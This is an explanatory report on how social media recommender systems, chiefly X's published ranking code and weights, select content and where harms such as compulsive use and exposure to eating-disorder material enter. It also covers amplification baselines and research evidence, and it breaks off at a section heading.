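# How ranking and recommendation systems select content and where harm enters

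## What recommender systems do and how harm from them is studied

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a particular person from a pool too large to browse. On social media it fills the main feed, and related systems pick the next video, suggest accounts to follow and choose which notifications to send. Some selection is hard to avoid. Instagram reported that people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds in 2016, just before it began ranking them (cited in Narayanan 2023, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

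### From opening the app to the next post

When a person opens Instagram, the software runs through a series of stages before the first post appears. Most large platforms share these stages. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, pieced them together from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

1. Candidate retrieval cuts the pool, which may hold millions of posts, to about 500 that might plausibly interest this person. Some are in-network, meaning that they come from accounts the person follows. The rest are out-of-network.
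2. Filtering takes out posts that break the platform's rules. Platforms often do most of this before retrieval, once for everybody, and may repeat it later.
3. Scoring gives each remaining post a number. A ranking model predicts how likely the person is to like the post, comment on it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each prediction by a scoring weight and adds up the results.
4. Re-ranking adjusts the order so that the list works as a whole. Instagram's Explore page, for instance, penalises successive posts by the same author.
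5. Display puts the top of the list on the screen, usually with advertisements from a separate system. The interface determines whether the next item waits for a tap or starts by itself.
6. The platform records how the person responds, and the record becomes training data for later predictions.

In its simplest form the score looks like this, where P stands for a predicted probability, each w is a weight, and the penalties cover such things as a high chance that the post comes from an ad farm:

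score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) − penalties

The recorded behaviour is what the industry calls engagement: clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. Narayanan explains that engagement appeals to engineers because it can be measured for every post shown. A platform may care about whether people will still be glad of the app next year, but it cannot connect that to the choice of one post at one moment. He put the share of recommended posts that draw any engagement below 1% on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok. The systems are poor at predicting whether one person will respond to one post. They do much better in the aggregate, at finding posts that many people will respond to and at matching obscure posts to the few who care.

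### Where harm can enter

Harm can start before the first stage, in the supply of content. A recommender can only choose from what people post, and people post with the ranking in mind. Clickbait thumbnails spread on YouTube while it ranked videos by how often viewers clicked on them, until it switched to watch time in 2012. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote that people engage more with content the closer it comes to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. He called this pattern natural. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) dispute that in *Better Feeds*, a report by a working group of academics and former platform staff, because creators learn to make such posts when the ranking rewards them.

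Even a good post cannot rank well unless retrieval first selects it as a candidate. Systems that suggest accounts raise a related concern, as plaintiffs in American lawsuits allege that platforms recommended children's profiles to strangers who had no friends in common with them.

The predictions can go wrong because the model works from patterns in behaviour without accounting for the reasons behind them. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) notes that a system may associate videos that promote eating disorders with videos about recovering from them, and so recommend the harmful videos to people who are trying to recover. Accurate predictions can also lead to harm. For example, if the scoring weights count comments heavily, posts that start arguments will rank higher.

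The rules applied after scoring can affect how much harm a system does. Scoring treats each post separately, so without a rule against repetition, ten posts about dieting, each acceptable on its own, can appear in a row.

Harm can also enter through the interface, since autoplay and endless scrolling can lengthen a session without changing the order of posts. The European Commission enforces the Digital Services Act, which obliges the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and it has pursued problems with both interface and selection at TikTok. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), from February, concerns infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications as well as the personalised recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026,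 *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A second preliminary finding against TikTok, in November, concerns "rabbit holes", in which the feed keeps returning to one kind of harmful material. In July, the Commission also objected to autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). American courts have heard cases over similar features.

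The last entry point for harm is the feedback loop, in which a system learns from behaviour that its own earlier choices shaped. If someone lingers on a sad video, perhaps by accident, the feed offers more sad videos. The person then has more chances to linger, and the log of their behaviour comes to look like evidence of a settled taste.

### The harms, and who bears them

Researchers classify harms by where they start or by how they affect people, and *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (Herlihy, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reviews schemes of both kinds. Categories from the two kinds of scheme don't correspond one to one. For example, a badly chosen ranking weight might spread falsehoods on one platform and insults on another.

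Five allegations about recommender systems recur in public debate. One is that they encourage compulsive use, which can harm people's sleep or well-being even if no single item is objectionable. Another is that they show vulnerable people material on self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* (Dittmer, 2026) describes Amnesty International research in which children who engaged with videos about mental health could end up with a feed full of depressive and suicidal ones. Critics also blame recommenders for spreading false information and for hostility between political groups. Researchers often measure that hostility as affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and towards the other. The fifth allegation is unequal exposure. Narayanan quotes a figure that the top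 1% of authors on Twitter (now X) received 80% of all views.

These harms fall on different people. Compulsive use hurts the viewer, and unequal exposure hurts creators whose work is ranked low. Incitement hurts people who may never have opened the app, as with the anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook that United Nations investigators examined in Myanmar. Narayanan reserves the term "harm to society" for damage that is more than the sum of injuries to individuals, and his main example is the weakening of institutions. Science and journalism have their own ways of judging quality, such as peer review, and a feed that ranks by engagement does not use them. Such a feed can make a country's journalism worse even if its readers enjoy using it.

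### What a full case has to establish

A researcher who claims that a ranking algorithm harms society has to show three things. The first is that the ranking changes what people are exposed to. The second is that this exposure changes their mood, beliefs, sleep or conduct. The third is that those changes add up across a population without fading or cancelling out. Showing harm to a single viewer requires only the first two. For claims about autoplay, the first step is instead to show that the interface changes how long people stay.

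Evidence for one step in the path from ranking to harm is often treated as evidence for the whole path. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) cites meta-reviews that found detectable risks in 8% to 10% of recommendations. That is a large share, but it measures only exposure. It doesn't compare the ranking with another one or show what happened to the viewers.

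Even the first link can hold for automated accounts but fail for people, who may not choose what an algorithm offers. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) describes how automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations arrive at increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, while records of real users suggest that most of them reach extreme content by other routes, such as links from other websites.

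Moehring and colleagues regard it as well established that long hours on social media reduce adolescents' sleep, and that poor sleep raises the risk of depression. They think it is plausible that feeds ranked by engagement are responsible, but say this needs more research.

The third link is the hardest to test. Platforms judge most changes with A/B tests, randomised comparisons between two versions of a product, which assume that one user's behaviour does not depend on another's. But if a ranking damages public debate, it damages it for the control group too. Simulation is one way around this problem. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, with separate settings for what users saw and how they reacted.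 When they gave every simulated user a chronological feed, attention spread over more sources and audiences became less segregated in every month they modelled. An earlier experiment that switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed found no detectable effect on individuals' polarization, but it was not designed to detect a change in the structure of the debate. The Italian result deserves some caution because the model overstates how segregated the debate was even before the feed is changed.

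### Amplified compared with what?

The usual word for the first link is amplification, and EU DisinfoLab's *Mapping Algorithmic Amplification* (2025) found it poorly defined across universities, civil society and industry. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, identified three meanings in circulation: more reach than a post would have had under another design, reach of any kind, and reach among people who did not ask for the post. On the second meaning a platform amplifies everything it shows, and the word does no work. The first can be measured:

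amplification = impressions under the algorithm ÷ impressions under the baseline

An impression is one person seeing one item. A ratio of 2 means twice the exposure that the baseline would have given, so the result depends on the baseline as much as on the algorithm. In a later article, *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023), the same three researchers add that the comparison should separate the algorithm's contribution from that of user behaviour. It should also state a time span, because in some experiments people took three to six months to adapt to a new ranking.

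The most common baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, usually along with whatever those accounts have reshared. One advantage is that such feeds already exist. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the old one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) used X's chronological Following feed as its baseline. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of that feed, and their share was 39.2% higher in the ranked For You feed, or about 5.4%. But For You also draws on accounts the person does not follow, so the increase reflects the whole effect of switching feeds, not just the effect of ranking.

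Chronological order is not neutral either. It favours accounts that post constantly, it has no defence against spam, and on YouTube or Spotify a list of every new upload would be useless. Less obviously, it reflects past recommendations, because they helped determine whom people follow. *The Myth of the Algorithm* (Lum and Lazovich, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) demonstrates this with a simulation of 100 accounts with the same mix of interests. The algorithm showed each account the posts closest to its own interests, but gave a favoured group an undeserved boost. Each account had a 5% chance of following an account it was shown. After 50 rounds, the researchers measured amplification against chronological order. When the same boost had been present throughout, they found no amplification, because the favoured group had already gained extra followers. When the earlier rounds had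 been unbiased, a large boost gave the group about four times the impressions.

Random order removes the influence of the follow network, but the result then depends on what is in the content pool. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared how often works with content warnings appeared in recommendations and in people's own histories. On film data, where warnings were rare, random selection produced fewer such works than people's histories contained. On data from the fan-fiction site AO3, where warnings were common, random selection amplified them more than any other method tested, and the personalised recommender reduced them. People do not read random samples of the internet, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) likewise denies that a topic's share of all available content is a neutral standard.

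The third candidate is what the person would have sought out unaided. This is closest to what people usually mean when they accuse an app of pushing something on someone, but it is the hardest to observe. Viewing histories are a poor substitute because earlier recommendations shaped them. People also use recommenders to find things they would not have known to look for. A person in crisis may look for material about suicide, and a feed that supplies it may do harm even though it amplifies nothing by this standard.

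Lum and Lazovich suggest dropping the baseline for that kind of content and counting how many people see it. Researchers still need comparisons to measure unequal exposure, or to claim that a different ranking would have done better.

### Which evidence tests which link

All of this research is limited by researchers' access to data. Moehring and colleagues note that studies concentrate on Twitter, because its text was easy to analyse and its data was once easy to get, so findings may not carry over to video apps. The table lists what each kind of evidence can show. In a test-account audit, researchers run artificial accounts and record what the platform recommends to them. In a data donation, real users give researchers records of their own feeds.

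| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published code, engineering papers and scoring formulas | How the ranking could change exposure | What anyone actually saw |
| Theory and simulation | Whether a mechanism could cause harm, including by adding up across many people | Whether real people behave as the model assumes |
| Test-account audits | Ranking to exposure, with behaviour under the researcher's control | Whether people follow the same paths |
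| Donated data | What real people saw | How far their own choices explain it |
| Surveys matched to feeds | Whether people value what the ranking shows them | Lasting effects on them |
| Experiments that switch off or replace the ranking | Ranking to exposure, and exposure to changes in people | Effects on society, and usually effects over years |
| Tests of user controls, demotion and limits on recommendation | Whether one particular remedy reduces exposure | Whether less exposure leaves people better off |
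| Company documents and court records | Internal findings on any link, and what executives knew | What the company never studied or disclosed |

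## Code and engineering papers: how posts are found, filtered and ranked

X is the only major social network that has published parts of the code behind its feed. The code is in two public repositories (collections of files) on GitHub. The company opened the first in March 2023 and last changed it substantially in September 2025. In January 2026 it published a rewritten system in the second. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to update the second repository every four weeks, PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The fullest release, on 13 August 2026, included the settings X uses to rank posts and made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to the TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Engineers at YouTube, Meta, Kuaishou (a Chinese video app) and ByteDance (the company that built TikTok) have mostly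 published papers instead.

Someone with 800 followers posts a few lines about recovering from an eating disorder. That afternoon, a follower and a stranger who has been reading about the subject both open X's For You feed.

### Finding the post

For each of them, X gathers a few thousand candidates from several sources. For the follower, a service called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and returns those from accounts the follower follows. In the January code it held the last 48 hours of posts and returned the newest first, according to a walkthrough by codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. This favors people who post all day, because someone who posts once a week is absent from the pool most of the time.

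To reach the stranger, the post needs another route. The main one is Phoenix retrieval, which uses a common design called a two-tower model:

1. One neural network, the user tower, turns the viewer's features and past likes, replies and other actions into a vector, which is a list of numbers.
2. A second network, the candidate tower, turns each post and its author into a vector of the same length. X can do this in advance, because the result does not depend on who is looking.
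3. The software scales every vector to length 1 and measures closeness with a dot product: it multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.
4. A search returns the posts with the highest dot products.

Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and the stranger's was (0.8, 0.6). (Even the small demonstration model that X has released uses 256.)

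| Post | Vector | Dot product with the stranger's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering from an eating disorder | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Extreme dieting tips | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.768 + 0.168 = 0.936 |
| Baking bread | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 |
| Football results | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

If the search returns two posts, the stranger gets the recovery post and the dieting tips. This happens because training moves a viewer's vector towards the posts the viewer engaged with, so posts that attract the same people end up close together, whatever drew those people to them. To keep the two kinds of post apart, a platform would have to add another signal, such as a content label, or remove the harmful post at a later stage.

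Comparing the viewer with every post on X would take too long, so systems of this kind usually run an approximate nearest-neighbour search. One method sorts the post vectors into groups beforehand and searches only the groups closest to the viewer. With 10 million posts in 1,000 equal groups, searching the ten nearest groups takes about 100,000 comparisons, or 1% of the total. This method sometimes misses a close post that sits over a group boundary. Codepointer thinks X probably searches this way, but *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, reports that the release does not include the server that does the live searching.

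The other way to find posts by strangers is SimClusters, which sorts accounts into communities of interest and looks for posts that suit the viewer's communities. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen who audited the older repository, report that it grouped about 20 million accounts into 145,000 communities. They could not tell what any of the communities represented. They also found that the older system looked up one of its SimClusters scores only for posts with at least nine likes. This threshold saves computing time, but it puts people with small followings at a disadvantage before any model has evaluated their posts.

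### Added data and the first filters

X next attaches data to each candidate post, a step its engineers call hydration. In the documentation for its May release, X (2026) lists the post's text and media, the author's name and verification status, engagement counts, language and signals about whether advertisers would object to the content. X also loads information about the viewer, including which accounts follow them back and what the feed has already shown them.

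Filters then remove duplicates, posts the viewer has already seen, posts from accounts the viewer has blocked or muted, and posts with words the viewer has muted. The block and mute filters protect only viewers who have already set them up. If a viewer has muted the word "fasting", the filter will remove a dieting post that uses the word but not one that avoids it.

The system also limits posts by age. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, puts the limit at 48 hours, the same as in the older repository. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, reports different limits for different sources and calls a single 48-hour rule too broad a description. Either way, the limit keeps old news out of the feed but gives posts that gain attention slowly little time to find readers. A careful correction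 can appear after the false post has reached most of its readers, and the ranking then has no way to send the correction to those same people.

### What Phoenix predicts, and what it cannot see

The surviving candidates go to the ranking model, also called Phoenix. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model that Musk's company xAI had released openly. Phoenix uses the viewer's engagement history to predict their reactions to each candidate, including negative ones such as reporting the post. The January version made 18 such predictions and estimated viewing time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counted about sixty outputs in August. The predictions go into the weighted sum that gives each post its score.

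X says Phoenix replaces "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". In older designs, engineers chose the model's inputs, such as how often a viewer had replied to an author. Phoenix learns such patterns from behaviour alone. This gives engineers fewer chances to build in their own assumptions, but it also makes a bad recommendation harder to trace to anyone's decision. If a viewer reads diet posts late at night, their history will show that they read them, but probably not whether they regretted it.

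The ranking model scores each candidate independently of the others. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets each part of the input draw on every other part. X uses a mask to block some of those connections, so that a candidate can draw on the viewer's history and on itself but not on other candidates. Because the score doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, X can store and reuse it. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes, and if the viewer refreshes within that time and at least 500 remain available, it skips the main retrieval and scoring steps.

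Phoenix cannot evaluate a feed as a whole, so seven dieting posts do not lower the score of an eighth. It also cannot account for two posts making the same joke, or for a rebuttal being more useful next to the claim it answers.

### Adjusting the order

X first adjusts the scores of posts that the viewer seems likely to dislike. If the negative predictions for these posts outweigh the positive ones, the system compresses their scores into a narrow band just above zero, below all other posts' scores.

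The next adjustment could help the recovery post. In the August settings, X may lift one post towards the fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed if it is under 24 hours old, has fewer than 1,000 impressions and comes from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers. This reduces the advantage of accounts that already have an audience. It also tests a stranger's post on people before there is much evidence about how they will react.

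X then discounts repeated posts by one author. The multipliers that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports fit this formula, where n is the number of posts by the same author already ranked higher:

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

An author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%. The multiplier never falls below 25%, so a prolific author can still take several places if the scores are high enough. The rule reduces scores for repeated authors but not for repeated subjects, so if ten accounts each post one piece of dieting advice, all ten posts keep their full scores.

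The system also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. For the stranger, the recovery post therefore loses a quarter of its score, and a second post by the same author would keep only about 47% (0.625 × 0.75). The same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows, but not to their original posts. It reduces exposure to strangers' content but doesn't cap it, because a post with a high enough score can still rank well after the discount.

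How much a score multiplier changes a post's reach depends on the competing posts and on how people react once they see it, so a factor of 0.75 does not mean 25% fewer viewers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* made this point about the 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of paying users by two to four. Their gain in reach could have been smaller or larger than that.

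The last adjustment is meant to add variety. X uses a method called a determinantal point process, which gives a higher value to sets of posts that have high scores and differ from one another. In the standard version, two posts with scores a and b and similarity s have a combined value of a² × b² × (1 − s²). Suppose the first post chosen scores 1. A second post that also scores 1 but has a similarity of 0.9 to the first gives the pair a value of 0.19. A post that scores only 0.7 but has a similarity of 0.1 gives the pair a value of about 0.49, so it is chosen instead. X's version has a setting that shifts the balance between score and variety, and it works on roughly the top 150 posts. After choosing the set, it sorts the posts by score.

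This stage could break up a run of dieting posts, but how well it works depends on how the system measures similarity. A sad video and a cheerful recipe might both push someone towards skipping meals without resembling each other in any way the system measures.

### Safety labels and advertisements

X selects 50 posts but shows 35, because a safety check after ranking will remove some of them. By then, separate systems have attached labels for spam, malicious links, sexual content, violence, hateful speech and other problems. The check can let each post through, put it behind a warning or drop it.

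According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X drops 26 of its checks on a post when the viewer follows the author. Some of these checks use "high recall" classifiers, which X tunes to catch as much spam as possible even though they will also catch innocent posts. If one of them wrongly labels the recovery post, strangers won't see the post, but followers still can. The author may notice only that new readers have stopped arriving. The classifiers can also miss harmful posts, and those posts face fewer checks when they come from an account the viewer follows.

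Protection from abuse in the replies also depends on who posted. In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, Clayton Bax examined one part of the August code. A language model reads a thread and suggests which replies are coordinated spam, and fixed rules then confirm or reject each suggestion. A confirmed reply gets a ranking score of zero and a label that limits its visibility. But the system ignores threads whose first author has fewer than 1,000 followers. The person writing about recovery has 800, so the system would not act on coordinated replies under the post. It also exempts replies from accounts with high internal reputation scores and from those with the grey badge that X gives to governments and multilateral organisations. Bax calls these exclusions policy decisions rather than engineering ones, and X's announcement did not mention them.

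X introduced a tool called Under the Hood on the same day as the August code. It lets users download a file summarising the labels X applied to their account and posts over the past month. Users must have posted at least ten times in that month, and Antipov describes a pilot that began with a random group of accounts at least a year old. The tool can show people in the pilot that labels may have reduced their reach, but it reports totals, so it is less useful for finding out which post was responsible. It also covers only labels, and an unlabelled post can fail to spread because Phoenix predicted that few people would respond.

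Advertising can change the order again. The default system divides the ranked posts by whether they are safe for brands to appear beside, and it can move ordinary posts so that ads appear next to suitable ones. A post about an eating disorder might well be classed as unsafe for brands. The release includes the rules for placing ads but not the auction that chooses which ads to show.

### Position bias and the YouTube papers

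Every ranking model described so far learns from records of how people responded to earlier feeds. Those records are distorted by position bias, which means that people click on the first item partly because it is first. Suppose two equally good videos each appear 1,000 times. One is always at the top and gets 100 clicks, while the other is always in tenth place and gets 20. A model that ignores position will rate the first video as five times as attractive and keep it at the top, where it will collect more clicks.

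Two influential papers by YouTube's engineers deal with distortions of this kind. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system YouTube used at the time. One network narrowed millions of videos to hundreds using a nearest-neighbour search, and a second ranked those by expected watch time. The engineers trained the first network on all viewing of YouTube videos, including on other websites, because a system that learned only from its own recommendations would struggle to discover anything new. They also gave the model the age of each training example, because without it the model tended to favour older videos, which had had more time to collect views.

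Zhao and colleagues addressed position directly in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (2019). They added a small side network that received the position of each video and the type of device. During training, the system combined the two networks like this:

prediction = f(viewer, video) + g(position, device)

Here f is the main model and g is the side network. A function then turns their sum into a probability. Because g can account for the clicks that come from being at the top, those clicks raise f's score for the video less. When the system ranks new videos, it leaves the position out.

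That corrects for where a video appeared, but it cannot recover what a viewer would have done with videos that never appeared, which also contribute to the feedback loop. X has published a safeguard against a different distortion. According to Antipov, a report or a block counts for ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, which makes it harder for a group to bury a post by sharing its link in a chat and reporting it together.

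X's 2026 pipeline still has the two stages of YouTube's 2016 design. But YouTube's ranker used hundreds of features that engineers had prepared by hand, while newer systems rely more on long records of behaviour. Meta's design, described in *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Zhai and colleagues, 2024), treats a person's sequence of actions somewhat as a language model treats words. It has up to 1.5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. ByteDance's *Monolith* (Liu and colleagues, 2022) learns continuously from new behaviour and can update the live system within minutes. Rapid learning helps a feed follow a new interest, but it also speeds up the feedback loop.

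### Recommenders that generate the next item

A more recent design gives every item a short code and trains a model to generate the code of the item it recommends, much as a language model generates the next word. This replaces the search through stored vectors.

Rajput and colleagues, mostly at Google, set out the method in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (2023). The software takes a vector that describes an item's content, finds the closest match in a list of, say, 256 standard vectors, and records that match's number, for example 17. It subtracts the match from the original vector, finds the closest match to the remainder in a second list, and records 4. It repeats the process with a third list and records 92, so the item's code is 17-4-92. Three lists of 256 allow almost 17 million codes, and items with similar content tend to share their first numbers. The model takes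 the codes of what a person has watched and produces a new one, number by number. A new video can get a useful code before anyone has watched it, which helps with the old problem of unknown creators. The model can also produce a code that belongs to no item, so the system has to check for this.

Kuaishou has gone furthest in using this to merge retrieval and ranking. In *OneRec* (2025), Deng and colleagues trained one model to generate a whole session of videos. A second model, trained to predict which sessions people would prefer, then supplied examples of better and worse sessions for the first to learn from. According to a technical report later that year, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main apps. YouTube's *PLUM* (He and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model to write video codes but concentrates on retrieval. Meta appears to be heading the same way. Bekavac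 and Mayer quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on "merging LLMs with the recommendation systems" behind its apps.

OneRec produces a list in order, so each choice can take the earlier ones into account, which X's system cannot do because it scores each post separately. Such a model could learn to avoid an eighth dieting post, but that depends on the model that scores the sessions. If that model gives higher scores to sessions that stay on one subject because people watch them for longer, OneRec will learn to produce the run of dieting posts. A merged system also has fewer separate stages. X's engineers can discount strangers' posts by changing one number between two stages, and an outsider can find that number in the code. In a single generative model, much of that discount would be somewhere in the model's parameters.

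### An audit of the older code

Bekavac and Mayer studied how much an outsider can establish from released code. X's older repository has about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full, so they worked backwards from the finished feed. They first used X's public statements to list the parts that mattered. Then they started at the code that assembles the timeline and kept only the parts that the live feed could reach. They traced each part's data upstream until they reached its source in the code or the path left the code. Finally, they sorted the parts into four tiers.

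| Tier | What an auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The rule and its settings | The formula that scales an account's reputation to between 0 and 100 |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The rule, but not the settings X really uses | The discount for out-of-network posts, with a default of 0.75 that X may override |
| III. Interface only | That the code asks another system for a result | The labels that Grok, X's language model, attaches to posts |
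| IV. Opaque | Only a name | The list of "evergreen" posts, which X makes eligible for extra routes into feeds |

They tested the scheme by tracing a reply from a paying user to someone who did not follow that user. The age limit was in tier I. All 30 weights were in tier II and had a default value of zero. The model that predicted the viewer's reactions was in tier III because it ran on a server outside the release. After scoring, the default settings multiplied the reply's score by 0.75 twice, once because it came from a stranger and once because it was a reply, leaving about 56% of the original score.

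In all, they found 13 dead-ends, places where running code depends on something that X left out. The missing pieces include both ranking models, the values of the weights and the switches that determine which parts of the system are on. X also left out how Grok produces its labels, what the labels mean and which topics its category numbers stand for. The source of the evergreen list is missing too, as is an entire video product that feeds a carousel in the timeline. The code shows that Grok can label a post as spam or "low quality" and that a filter can remove a post it marks as spam, but the code doesn't define either term. As a result, nobody outside X can use it to work out how often Grok removes legitimate posts or who wrote them.

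One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, X uses the label only for measurement, and the researchers found no sign that it affects ranking. However, the system can log how many posts of each kind it served to each identified viewer, though this logging is off by default. The researchers could not determine whether anything else uses those records. They also could not determine how much a paid badge helps. The 2023 code multiplied paying authors' scores by four for viewers who followed them and by two for other viewers. Those multipliers are gone, but the ranking model still receives the badge as an input and may have learned to favour it.

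The repository still held unused parts of the 2023 system, with 36 references to settings that no longer existed. A reader who didn't check which code could run would have counted these references as further dead-ends or reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned.

### What the August 2026 release changed

Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the newer repository, because X's help pages still referred to the older one. Other people's readings of the newer code suggest that X has closed only some of the gaps.

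| Missing from the older repository | In the newer repository |
|---|---|
| Values of the ranking weights | Published in August; X has changed some since |
| The Phoenix ranking model | Code for training and running it, with a small demonstration version; the live model's parameters withheld |
| Switches for parts of the system | Many published; at least one still missing in late 2026 |
| The instructions behind Grok's labels | Withheld |

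The first row describes the largest advance, because outsiders can now see which predicted reactions X meant to reward in August. The demonstration version of Phoenix lets people see how the model works, but it has only two layers, and X's documentation describes the live model as larger. The demonstration cannot show why the stranger did or did not see the recovery post.

Late in the year, X began labelling posts that fish for replies, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading by an X user. Mick reports that X describes the label as excluding predicted replies from such a post's score, which would remove a reward for provocation. But the final switch for this rule is not in the public code, so Mick could only guess that X had turned it on.

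Bax found that X had removed the instructions it gives the language model in its reply-spam system. X's stated reason, in a note in the code, is to "reduce gameability". The argument has some force, because spammers would read the instructions too, but the removal also prevents people whose replies disappear from checking the standard X applied to them. *What's missing* adds that X blanked out several of the cutoffs for how severe a problem must be. Even with the instructions, an auditor would need the stored labels, because, as Bekavac and Mayer point out, a language model may label the same post differently on a second run.

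John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had a broader objection to the January release. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), he called the code "redacted" and said that such releases give a pretence of transparency. The August version answers part of that complaint. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders could now run some of the systems themselves. Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that X let some academics it did not name see the code before publication.

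No outsider can confirm that the published code is what runs on X's servers. The company can change a setting at any time or test different settings on different groups of users. The older repository received only two substantial updates in its first two and a half years, although Musk had said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. The newer one has been kept more current, but X may already have changed the system that each release describes. Researchers have to compare the code with the feeds that people receive to find out whether X discounts a stranger's post or drops a mislabelled one.

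## Published scoring formulas: what the ranking rewards

X and several other platforms rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. Written for any number of reactions, the formula is:

score = w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₙ × pₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is that reaction's weight in the score, which is negative for unwelcome reactions such as reports. Some terms use an expected amount, such as seconds of viewing, instead of a probability. Engineers call this step the value model, according to recsysml's *Ranking Models explained*.

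*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the predictions as a forecasting task and the weights as a judgment by the platform. If a model gives many posts a 10% chance of a like, about 10% of them should get one. Engineers can check that forecast against what happens, but they cannot check in the same way whether a reply is worth ten likes.

Adding the terms together also makes reactions interchangeable. If a like has a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5, ten percentage points of like probability make up for one point of reply probability. Li and Gao argue that this helps unreliable sources. They compared tweets about the 2024 American election that had drawn the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on tweets that linked to low-credibility sites and 46.4% on tweets that linked to high-credibility ones. In a weighted sum, quick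 reactions can make up for the missing replies whatever the weights are, and changing the weights did little to help in their simulation.

### X's weights from 2023 to 2026

Twitter was the first major platform to publish its formula, according to Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute article on the 2023 release. The company kept the weights outside the code because it changed them often, and it revised the published list soon after releasing it. According to Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023), a reply was worth 27 reposts in the first version, and a reply that the post's author answered was worth 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reproduces the revised list, which cut the reply weight to 13.5.

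The 2023 column below gives the revised values from Twitter's documentation. Antipov reports the August 2026 values, and Mick reports the December ones. A dash means Mick's December post gives no figure.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Sending the post in a private message | no term | 5 | 5 |
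| Copying the link | no term | 20 | 20 |
| Following the author | no term | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | part of negative feedback, −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | part of negative feedback, −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | part of negative feedback, −74 | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The 2023 category of negative feedback was broader than "not interested". It covered the chance that the viewer would ask to see less of the post or its author, or would mute or block the author. The 2026 model predicts these reactions separately.

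X changed the "not interested" weight four times between August and early December, from −43.2 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and then −55.72. Mick presents the last change as a heavier penalty, which is true compared with the week before. But doubling every weight would leave the order of posts the same, so the ratios between weights matter more than their sizes. The weight for a like rose faster over the whole period, so "not interested" went from 86 times the weight of a like in August to about 79 times in December.

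### How new weights can reverse the order of two posts

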